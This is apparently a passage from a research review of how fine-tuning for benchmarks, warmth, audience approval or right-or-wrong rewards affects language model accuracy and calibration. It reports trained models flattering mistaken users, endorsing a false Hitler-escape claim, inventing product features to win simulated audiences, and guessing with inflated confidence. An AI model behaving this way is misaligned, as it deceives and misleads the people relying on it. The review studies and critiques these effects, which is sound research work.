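Moving every definition is an extreme test. A real revision of the guidelines is more likely to shift a boundary, such as whether a vigil counts as a protest, and the experiment doesn't cover that. The original labels are also imperfect, since 40 of the protest texts appear in the training data with conflicting labels. Still, a developer who rewrites the guidelines but keeps fine-tuning on the old labels could easily end up with a model that follows the old rules more closely, and its higher score on a test set built from those labels would look like progress.

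### Conversations from Chatbot Arena

The experiment at the start of this reference had a third model, which makes the fall in MMLU look less serious. *The Leaderboard Illusion* fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere on three mixtures of data. In these mixtures, 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Arena conversations, and the rest came from a private collection that covered instruction following, maths, code and several languages. Each run used about 166,000 examples.

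| Arena examples | Other examples | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 166,000 | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 50,000 | 116,000 | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 116,000 | 50,000 | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The first 50,000 Arena examples raised the win rate by 19 points, and the next 66,000 raised it by 7. Both increases are significant, since ArenaHard has 500 prompts and a difference of about 6 points would be enough. The last model's win rate was 49.9%, which put it level with its opponent, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers hadn't tuned the mixture or the training settings, and they regard the gain as a lower bound on what a company with Arena data could achieve.

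As the share of Arena conversations rose, MMLU fell by 2.1 points and then recovered 1.5 of them. If Arena conversations damaged the model's knowledge, the model trained on the most of them should have scored lowest. The same is true if the damage came from losing the maths, code and instruction data they displaced, because the 70% mixture had the least of that data. With only one training run per mixture, both changes could be due to randomness in training. The 70% model scored only 0.6 points below the model with no Arena data, a difference that could also be chance.

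The paper's main text describes these numbers as "a clear divergence in performance trends", while an appendix says that the models "achieve very similar scores" on MMLU. The appendix's description fits the data better. Training on Arena conversations more than doubled the ArenaHard win rate without improving MMLU, so the higher win rate is no evidence of broader knowledge. But the experiment doesn't establish a trade-off.

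Part of the gain may come from familiar questions. Arena visitors repeat themselves and each other. In a sample of 197,217 conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, about a fifth of each month's prompts were duplicates on average, and 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January. Practice on common questions does help the people who ask them, but it helps less with other work. The judge also complicates matters, since GPT-4o compared the answers and no people did. (Companies can also raise an Arena rating without any such training, by testing many private versions of a model and publishing the best.)

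Another mixture, with the same amount of chat data from a source other than the Arena, would show whether the Arena's prompts and style matter or whether any chat data would have the same effect.

### Preference training and school maths

Some experiments with preference data found much larger falls. Many of them used GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school maths word problems. Two scores on it usually have to differ by 3 to 4 points for the difference to be significant.

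Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, used direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it computes the margin

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ a constant. Training reduces $-\log\sigma(m)$, with $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and so pushes the margin up. Only the difference between the two terms counts. Both answers can become less likely, as long as the rejected one loses more.

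The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had judged answers by several models. The researchers suspected that some pairs were too hard for a small model to learn from. To find them, they trained models on random halves of the data and measured each model's loss on the other half. Their method, Selective DPO, trains on only the easiest 50% of pairs, in order from easy to hard. In a test on a smaller dataset, reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help, which suggests that the hard pairs weren't mainly labelling errors.

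They measured chat quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with its own. The win rates here include a correction for length. These are the results for a Mistral-7B model that had already been through imitation training:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 8.4% | 40.7% | 59.8% |
| DPO on all pairs | 15.1% | 30.4% | 57.4% |
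| DPO on the easiest half | 27.1% | 14.5% | 59.3% |

Training on the easiest half more than tripled the win rate and cut the maths score by almost two thirds. MMLU barely changed, so the decline wasn't general. The win rate may also overstate how good the trained models are, because one version of GPT-4 supplied the preferences and another judged the test, a form of metric interference already known from machine translation.

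*As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares several preference methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for chat. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a training pair. The benchmarks included ArenaHard, judged by GPT-4o mini, and MMLU-Redux, a rechecked subset of MMLU.

| Training | ArenaHard win rate | GSM8K | MMLU-Redux |
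|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.1% | 78.5% | 62.4% |
| DPO | 62.2% | 70.5% | 56.4% |
| SimPO | 52.5% | 56.6% | 55.0% |
| IPO | 51.3% | 79.9% | 59.8% |
| KTO | 45.8% | 78.8% | 63.7% |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model and averages an answer's log-probability over its length. IPO trains toward a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, and KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad.

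SimPO and IPO reached practically the same win rate, yet their GSM8K scores differ by 23 points, so SimPO's gain in chat did not require its loss in maths. KTO raised the win rate by almost ten points without lowering either of the other scores. DPO had the best win rate, 62%, but lost 8 points on GSM8K and 6 on MMLU-Redux. The results from these five models don't establish whether another recipe could have reached 62% without those losses. With Google's Gemma-2-9B-it as the starting model, DPO raised the ArenaHard win rate from 54.5% to 81.3%, while GSM8K went from 87.9% to 88.5% and MMLU-Redux from 72.7% to 72.8%.

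Mao and colleagues trace DPO's trouble with maths data to pairs of nearly identical answers. Suppose two solutions differ in one token, and the starting model gives both versions equal probability. Training then raises the right token's probability to 0.8 and lowers the wrong one's to 0.05. The model has clearly learned the difference, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin $m$ is only $0.1 \times \ln 16 = 0.28$. The strength of each further update is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which has dropped only from 0.50 to 0.43. Training therefore keeps lowering the wrong token's probability, which can disturb other outputs.

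This explanation fits datasets full of maths pairs better than the general chat prompts behind the table. For the chat prompts, the researchers suggest overfitting. Of the four methods whose output probabilities they examined, SimPO had moved furthest from its starting model. That is consistent with its large losses, but it is a single comparison of only a few methods.

Other researchers have repeated parts of this work, with mixed results. In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the same Mistral starting model as Gao, Li and colleagues and also found that DPO lowered its scores, from 38.8% to 31.8% on GSM8K and from 59.7% to 57.4% on MMLU. KTO raised GSM8K to 46.6%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where Mao and colleagues had found an 8-point loss on GSM8K after DPO, Liu and colleagues found almost none (75.7% to 75.4%). *MaPPO* (2025) reports a small gain for DPO on that model, from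 73.4% to 75.5%, which could be chance. MMLU stayed level, and the score on a test of following explicit instructions rose from 70.4% to 77.0%. GPQA, a set of a few hundred very hard science questions, fell from 30.2% to 27.5%, which could also be chance because the set is so small.

Different training runs probably explain some of this. They don't explain the SimPO results, because Mao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues appear to have tested the same published model. Mao and colleagues gave it each GSM8K problem without examples, and it scored 21.9 points below the starting model. Liu and colleagues followed a public leaderboard's procedure, which puts five solved problems before each question, and it scored 5.0 points below. Solved problems show a model how to lay out its work and its answer, so a good part of the larger loss may have been a change in how the model responds to a question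 without examples.

Liu and colleagues argue that tests of general performance are "somewhat unrelated to the specific goals of alignment", which are helpfulness, truthfulness and doing what the user intended. This understates the overlap, since arithmetic is part of being helpful when someone asks an assistant to split a bill. Their argument is stronger when a score fell only because of how the test parses answers.

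### Right answers in the wrong format

The scoring program for GSM8K expects the final number after a row of hash marks. Gao, Li and colleagues found that the Mistral model trained on the easiest half of the pairs often reached the correct number but gave it in a conversational sentence, which the program marked as wrong. They also attribute the low score to leaving out the hard pairs, which contained much of the maths in the training data.

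They didn't measure how much each cause contributed. The model's correct answers fell from 537 to 191, leaving 1,128 marked wrong. For format to account for the whole fall, about 346 of those, or 31%, would have to contain the right number. Anyone with the outputs could check this by reading a hundred of those marked wrong.

When the researchers trained on the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50%, the score recovered to 28.6%, close to the result of ordinary DPO. The extra pairs could have preserved either the model's maths ability or its tendency to answer in the expected form, so this result doesn't separate the two causes.

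Results from other models make a general conflict between chat and maths unlikely. Selective DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a Llama-3-8B model by 18.7 points, the same gain as for Mistral, but Llama's GSM8K score fell by only 1.8 points, compared with 26.2 for Mistral. Qwen's GSM8K score fell by 1.0 point and Gemma's rose by 1.7. The changes for Llama, Qwen and Gemma are all small enough to be due to chance. Ordinary DPO raised GSM8K scores slightly for all three.

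Whether a formatting fault matters depends on how the answer is used. A person can read the number just as well in a friendly sentence, but a program that extracts it for a spreadsheet will fail just as the scoring program did. That program's owner would be right to prefer the older model.

### Selecting pretraining data to match a benchmark

A benchmark can also influence a model during pretraining, long before fine-tuning. In this first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of web documents, and developers choose which documents to keep. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes what happens when they choose documents that resemble a benchmark. This is data selection rather than fine-tuning, but it also adds a new source that determines what the model learns from.

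The method takes training questions from the chosen benchmarks and a sample of 10 million web documents. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It then ranks the documents by their similarity to each question and scores each document by its best rank for any question. The researchers train a fast classifier to recognise the top 10% of documents, use it to sort the rest of the collection, and keep the best-matching tenth of the text.

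The study used two groups of benchmarks. Core has ten standard tests, including MMLU, and Noncore has 39 others. The study compared its selections of training data with those of DCLM-Baseline, an existing quality filter, by training 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Documents selected by | Core average | Noncore average |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 |
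| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model built for Core came first on Core but third on Noncore, and the same reversal appeared with a second collection of web text. The researchers call this an example of Goodhart's law. It is closer to what Goodhart meant than the Arena result is, because Noncore's 39 varied tests are a reasonable stand-in for general ability, and a model's rank on Core stopped predicting its rank on Noncore once the researchers selected data for Core.

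However, the comparison isn't quite fair to the Core model, because the other two probably had an advantage on the Noncore tests, which were new to the Core model. One was built to match Noncore. The other, DCLM-Baseline, was developed through repeated trials against benchmarks, and the same project had assembled most of the Noncore tests. The Core model also came last only among three filters, which doesn't show that selecting for Core made a model worse than no filtering would have.

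Selecting for a single test had more drastic effects. In smaller runs on 140 billion tokens, the researchers targeted each Core benchmark separately. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short text, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

| Target | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Core average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
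| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten Core tests | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

Selecting text for HellaSwag left the model barely above guessing on MMLU, and its Core average was below the 56.0 that unfiltered text achieved. Selecting for all ten tests together produced by far the best average, though the model scored 1.6 points lower on HellaSwag, 4.1 lower on MMLU and 8.4 lower on TriviaQA than the models whose text was selected for each of those tests alone. Some of that loss is hard to avoid, because the amount of text is fixed and a document that helps with trivia takes the place of one that helps with something else. Most of the losses in the other rows came from leaving the remaining tests out of the selection target.

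Adding targets also improved scores on benchmarks that weren't targets. When the researchers selected for Noncore benchmarks and tested on Core, the average score stayed flat between one and five targets, then rose reliably as they added more.

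## Experiments that train for warmth or audience approval

Many developers train chatbots to sound friendly, because people turn to them for advice and company as well as for facts. Friendliness can't be graded against an answer key, so developers can give a model friendly answers to imitate, or reward it for answers that an audience prefers. Neither method directly checks whether the answers are true.

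### Training five models to sound warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026) measured how training for warmth affects accuracy. Its 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, has more detailed tables and a few slightly different figures.

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. The researchers sampled equal numbers of factual, creative, technical and other requests, for a total of 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 answers. GPT-4o rewrote each answer in the voice of a close, supportive friend, with instructions to keep every fact. The researchers then trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o.

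The researchers scored warmth by using GPT-2, an old language model, to compare how probable a text is after phrases like "My friend said" and after phrases like "The stranger said". Scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes. Human raters also found the retrained models warmer, which matters because the automatic score often disagrees with people. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) found that the score matched human judgments of which of two answers was more empathetic only 31% of the time.

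The accuracy tests were TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded to be about a relative) and Disinfo (conspiracy theories). The researchers used all 125 Disinfo questions and 500 from each of the others. Models gave free-text answers, and GPT-4o marked them. On a sample of these answers, GPT-4o agreed with two of the researchers 90% and 86% of the time.

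The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* includes two models' answers to the question of whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version suggested exploring "this intriguing piece of history together" and said that declassified American documents supported the escape.

### How much accuracy fell

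Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo (5.2 in the preprint) and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points in both the article and the preprint, based on a regression that controls for test and model. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The rise of 10 to 30 points given in the article's abstract describes the worse cases. In the preprint's breakdown by model and type of message, only about a third of the combinations reached 10 points.

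The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When a user stated a false belief ("I think the answer is London"), the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. The preprint reports a 7.6-point gap without a stated belief, so the belief added about 3.4 points. Remarks expressing sadness widened the gap most, to 11.9 points, while those expressing admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.24.

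The preprint's figures for individual models vary more. The table shows changes in accuracy after warmth training, in percentage points. The first four columns cover the four factual tests together.

| Model | Plain question | False belief | Sadness | Both | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | −0.3 | −5.2 | −13.0 | −15.1 | −8.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral-Small | −15.1 | −13.4 | −9.2 | −13.9 | 0.0 | −2.7 |
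| Qwen-32B | −9.7 | −13.2 | −20.8 | −27.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-70B | −4.8 | −4.5 | −11.5 | −10.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o | −4.1 | −6.8 | −2.3 | −6.9 | −2.1 | +0.8 |

Sadness made the loss much larger for Qwen and both Llama models, but smaller for Mistral and GPT-4o. The average effect of sadness across models therefore poorly predicts its effect on any particular model.

The last two columns were a check on general ability, and they would have misled anyone who relied on them. Mistral lost 15 points on plain factual questions while its MMLU score stayed at 70.5%. Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU and almost nothing on the plain questions. A developer who looked only at MMLU and GSM8K would have worried about Llama-8B and released Mistral. (GPT-4o's 2.1-point fall on MMLU is also probably real, since the confidence intervals don't overlap, although the article counts Llama-8B as the only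 exception.)

### What the controls rule out

MMLU and GSM8K scores barely changed in most models, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation. Changed behaviour is a better explanation, though the evidence would be stronger if the researchers had asked the same questions in both multiple-choice and free-text formats.

Weakened safety training doesn't explain the errors either. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, every model's refusal rate stayed within 2 points of the original model's. This result may depend on the training recipe, because *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that generic warmth training did weaken safety behaviour in its models.

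Warmth training changed how often models refused ordinary questions. The original Llama-70B declined 633 of 14,000 medical prompts, and the warm version declined only 50. MedQA scores excluded refusals, so the warm model was scored on some questions that the original had refused. Even if it got all of them wrong, that would add only about 4 percentage points to its MedQA error rate. Mistral and Qwen, which lost the most accuracy on plain questions, declined slightly more medical prompts after training.

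Answer length explains little of the rise in errors. Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and longer answers were slightly more accurate. Adjusting for length reduces the average rise from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The most informative control used the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style, direct and unemotional. The article reports results for Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o, the preprint only for the first two. Compared with the original models, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. According to the preprint, GPT-4o made the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any factual mistakes introduced by the warm rewriting should mostly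 have carried over. Factual mistakes in the training data are therefore an unlikely cause of the warm models' errors.

Cold training is not a neutral comparison, though, because it raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions from 78% to 85%. A direct style may improve scores by itself, which could hide a loss caused by the fine-tuning.

Finally, the researchers instructed the models to be warm without training them. Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B's accuracy rose by 4.4 points on plain questions and fell only when a mistaken user was also sad, angry or facing high stakes, by at most 3.7 points. The article describes the effect of instructions as weaker and less consistent than that of training.

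### A comparison with unrewritten answers

Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train any model on the original ShareGPT answers. Shi and colleagues did, in October 2026, using a larger version of the dataset with 15,870 conversations. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters each, once on the original answers and once on warm rewrites. These are the changes in accuracy from the untrained model, in percentage points:

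| Model and training answers | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | −2 | −9 | −2 |
| Llama, warm | −6 | −9 | −3 |
| Qwen, original | −5 | −9 | −3 |
| Qwen, warm | −9 | −6 | −4 |
| DeepSeek, original | −14 | −3 | −10 |
| DeepSeek, warm | −5 | −2 | −9 |

The models lost an average of 6.3 points when trained on the original answers and 5.9 when trained on the warm ones, so training on these conversations lowered their scores regardless of tone. Shi and colleagues suggest that long chats are poor preparation for single factual questions. One of the preprint's examples fits this explanation. When asked a plain question about a Scottish politician, the warm Mistral model began by apologising for "the mix-up earlier", although there had been no earlier exchange. It had apparently learned this phrasing from replies in the middle of training conversations.

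The reply's abstract goes too far when it concludes, "Warmth is not the root cause, the distribution shift is." All three of its models are small, and one of them, Llama-8B, was also the only model in the *Nature* experiment with a large fall on MMLU. The cold control used larger models, and training on the same conversations did them little or no harm. Nobody has yet published results for the obvious missing case, a large model trained on the unrewritten answers.

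The reply also couldn't properly test the finding about false beliefs. Its sycophancy test covers opinions on philosophy, politics and language research, not false beliefs. The models also sided with the user at least 93% of the time before warmth training, which left little room for an increase.

Together, the two studies support a narrower claim than either headline. With the same conversations and larger models, warm answers produced more errors than cold ones, so style affects the error rate. It is still unknown how much of the 7.43 points comes from warmth and how much from fine-tuning on old chat data.

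### Training on a simulated audience

Researchers can choose the style a model learns, as in warm rewriting, or let an audience choose it, as advertisers and campaigns do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles.

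For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, commented on the messages and picked one. In the simpler method, the model then trained on the message the majority preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the audience saw only the messages, so it could not penalise plausible inventions. After training, one pitch for a watch case praised its soft silicone, which the product description never mentions.

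El and Zou had GPT-4o check messages about 1,024 new items for each task. These are the results for text feedback, with win rates against the untrained model:

| Task and model | Win rate | Flagged as | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
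| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media rose from 1.6% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 1.0% to 1.4% for Llama.

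The abstract reports these changes as relative increases, which makes them look much larger. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's change from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts to 49. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs gains and harms from different training runs. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama trained by the simpler method, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback.

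Few messages were flagged, so chance can noticeably affect the results. By the usual formula for two separate samples, the only statistically significant changes in the table are Qwen's rise on social media, which is clearly significant, and Llama's fall on the same task, which barely is. El and Zou's reported margins come from repeating GPT-4o's check, so they leave out most of this noise. The untrained Llama model's populism rate was 23.0% in one set of tests and 20.9% in another, a gap about as large as the effect of training.

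The second set of tests described the audience by age, sex, education and income instead of using biographies. Win rates rose again. Misrepresentation and populism also rose again for both models under both methods, making them the most consistent harms. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The audience evidently affects what a model learns to do for approval.

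El and Zou tested one case with real people, who preferred the trained model's writing. Shown pairs of Llama's product descriptions, they chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated 55.9%. This result supports using the simulation to predict what sells, but it doesn't show what training on real customers would produce, because customers can look things up, return a disappointing product and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication.

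Deception also can't explain much of the gain in sales. Llama's win rate rose by 5.9 points, while the share of misleading pitches rose by 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, at least 5 points of the gain would have come from something else. If GPT-4o's checks are roughly right, a seller could have filtered out the misleading pitches and kept nearly all of the gain.

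### Do warmth and accuracy have to conflict?

An answer can be both warm and accurate. GPT-4o produced thousands of warm rewrites for the training data and was instructed to preserve the facts. If it mostly complied, the data contained answers that were warm and as accurate as the originals. In contrast, a model choosing between guessing and saying "I don't know" can give only one of those replies.

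Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link comes from what models learned earlier. People often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so warm language tends to appear alongside agreement in human writing. Training a model to be warmer may therefore also make it more likely to agree. Raters' preference for answers that agree with them, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) also describes, may have strengthened the link. No experiment here altered the earlier training data, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 suggests that the problem also occurs in products.

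If the link is learned, some ways of asking for warmth should cost less accuracy than others. Shi and colleagues gave an untrained Llama-8B several different instructions, with these results:

| Instruction | Empathy (1 to 5) | TruthfulQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be direct, no emotional language | 3.47 | 74.3% | 55.0% |
| Put accuracy first, be warm where appropriate | 3.78 | 79.9% | 58.6% |
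| Make emotional connection the highest priority | 4.69 | 67.7% | 51.6% |
| Warmth prompt from the *Nature* experiment | 4.67 | 57.9% | 42.6% |

The accuracy-first instruction scored higher than the direct one on all three measures, though the MedQA gain could be chance. The last two instructions produced almost the same empathy, but their TruthfulQA scores differ by 10 points, so a given amount of warmth doesn't always reduce accuracy by the same amount. Both very warm settings were still less accurate than the direct one.

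The losses were smaller in a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. When it prioritised emotional connection, its empathy score rose from 3.67 to 4.73, while its TruthfulQA and MedQA scores each fell by about a point, well within chance. Its score on school maths did drop, from 91.5% to 86.1%.

Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned their three small models on 4,803 warm answers to questions resembling the tests. Scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA stayed within 3 points of the original models' scores. This is weak evidence that a model can become warmer without losing accuracy, because the fine-tuning data included questions from some of the tests' own training sets and the models didn't become much warmer. Llama's empathy score on counselling questions rose by 0.14, compared with 0.81 after training on the warm ShareGPT answers. This time the researchers didn't train a version on neutral answers,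 a control that the *Nature* experiment also lacked.

Scores on one test, MASK, did fall in all three models, by 9 to 23 points. MASK tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. When the researchers instead matched the tone to the subject, with firm replies to mistaken users and warm ones to distressed users, MASK scores were 7 to 29 points higher than with uniform warmth. MASK has only 125 questions and its scores varied erratically in other runs, but the direction was the same each time. The firm replies also gave the model examples of disagreeing, so tone may not explain the whole difference.

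Warmth and accuracy can still conflict because of how people judge warmth. If raters experience any contradiction as cold, no reply to a mistaken user can earn full marks for both, however skilfully the model words it. Rewarding both together would not remove this conflict, and the developer would have to decide which matters more.

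## Experiments that reward only correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check whether a maths answer or a piece of code is right, rather than asking an audience which answer it prefers. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. This avoids the flaw in the legal experiment, whose reward ignored correctness. But the reward is still a proxy, because a model that admits it doesn't know gets the same 0 as one that answers wrongly.

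### Why the reward favours guessing

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, guessing scores 0.2 on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being correct is above zero, so a model that maximises this reward never abstains.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$, abstaining earns 0 and the chance of being right is $q$, then answering earns on average

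$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda,$$

which is positive only when $q > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident, and with a penalty of 4, more than 80%. The 20% guess now loses 0.6 on average at a penalty of 1. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, point out that any fixed penalty builds in a single attitude to risk, although a pub quiz and a pharmacy call for different ones.

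### Confidence and accuracy in Qwen3-8B

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with the right-or-wrong reward. They used GRPO, a common method that samples a group of responses to each problem (here, eight) and scores each one relative to the group's average. During training, the model's average confidence, estimated from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

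The researchers then measured calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), they sorted answers into bins by confidence and averaged the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its share of right answers. A second measure counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. A third, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks before and after training.

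| Measure | Token probabilities | Confidence stated in words |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% → 60.4% | 46.4% → 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| Error in overconfident bins | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues emphasise the rise from 0.312 to 0.362, but the other three error figures fell. They prefer the overconfidence measure to ECE, since ECE can fall just because a model gets more answers right. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why the overconfidence measure improved for stated confidence. The fall in AUROC is better evidence of harm, since it occurred with both kinds of confidence. A user can learn to adjust for a model that is always 30 points too confident, but if a model sounds equally sure of everything, its confidence is little help in deciding which answers to trust.

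The confidence figures also don't fit the reported expected calibration error (ECE), which can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. The researchers say they evaluated calibration on AIME 2024, a maths competition, where the trained model got 42.5% right. An average confidence of 0.98 would therefore mean an ECE of at least 0.55, but the paper reports 0.370. The two sets of figures probably come from different questions or different ways of measuring confidence.

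### Why accuracy and calibration might conflict

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on one correct response, which leaves it no uncertainty to express. However, spreading the probability over several correct responses would earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't require this collapse.

The second explanation is that the gradients for accuracy and calibration can conflict, as in the toy example with two scores. If the responses a model is surer of are more often right, a training step that makes right responses more probable also raises average confidence. But an overconfident model needs lower confidence to be well calibrated.

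The proof treats accuracy as fixed while confidence changes. But in the paper's own model, the step that raises average confidence raises accuracy by at least as much, so the gap between them doesn't widen. The proof therefore doesn't show that training for accuracy makes calibration worse. It does support the narrower conclusion that a reward that lowers confidence can also lower accuracy, which is a good reason to train the two separately.

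### Rewards that score confidence

Some researchers simply add the two aims together. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $c$ with each answer, and subtracted the squared distance between $c$ and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) from the usual reward. They call the method RLCR. For an answer with a chance $q$ of being right, the average reward is

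$$q - q(1-c)^2 - (1-q)c^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $c$ equals its true chance of being right $q$, where the reward is $q^2$. Since $q^2$ grows with $q$, the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true chance of being right. It therefore still guesses when unsure, but reports low confidence. A guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.04 if the model states 20% confidence and −0.6 if it claims certainty.

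Some penalties for miscalibration reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest one. If a logarithmic score replaces the squared distance, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 50% gets an average reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples to create uncertainty. They also tested the models on six other datasets.

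| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration errors in the middle row are what a model would get by claiming 100% confidence every time, since 1 − 0.630 is 0.37 and 1 − 0.539 is 0.46. The AUROC of 0.50 in both cases is consistent with this, because constant confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration on HotpotQA apparently improved only because the model got more answers right. On the other tests accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence made calibration worse. This would also explain why Ma and colleagues saw ECE fall as confidence became less informative.

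RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points. In a second experiment, where the models were trained on maths, RLCR scored 72.7% on maths and 50.9% on other subjects, compared with 72.9% and 52.5% for the ordinary reward. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty, without changing the reward, lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Ma and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy. RLCR averaged 56.5% in their tests, compared with 60.4% for the right-or-wrong reward. Some of the gap comes from asking the model to state its confidence, because the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward also dropped to 57.4% when it had to do so.

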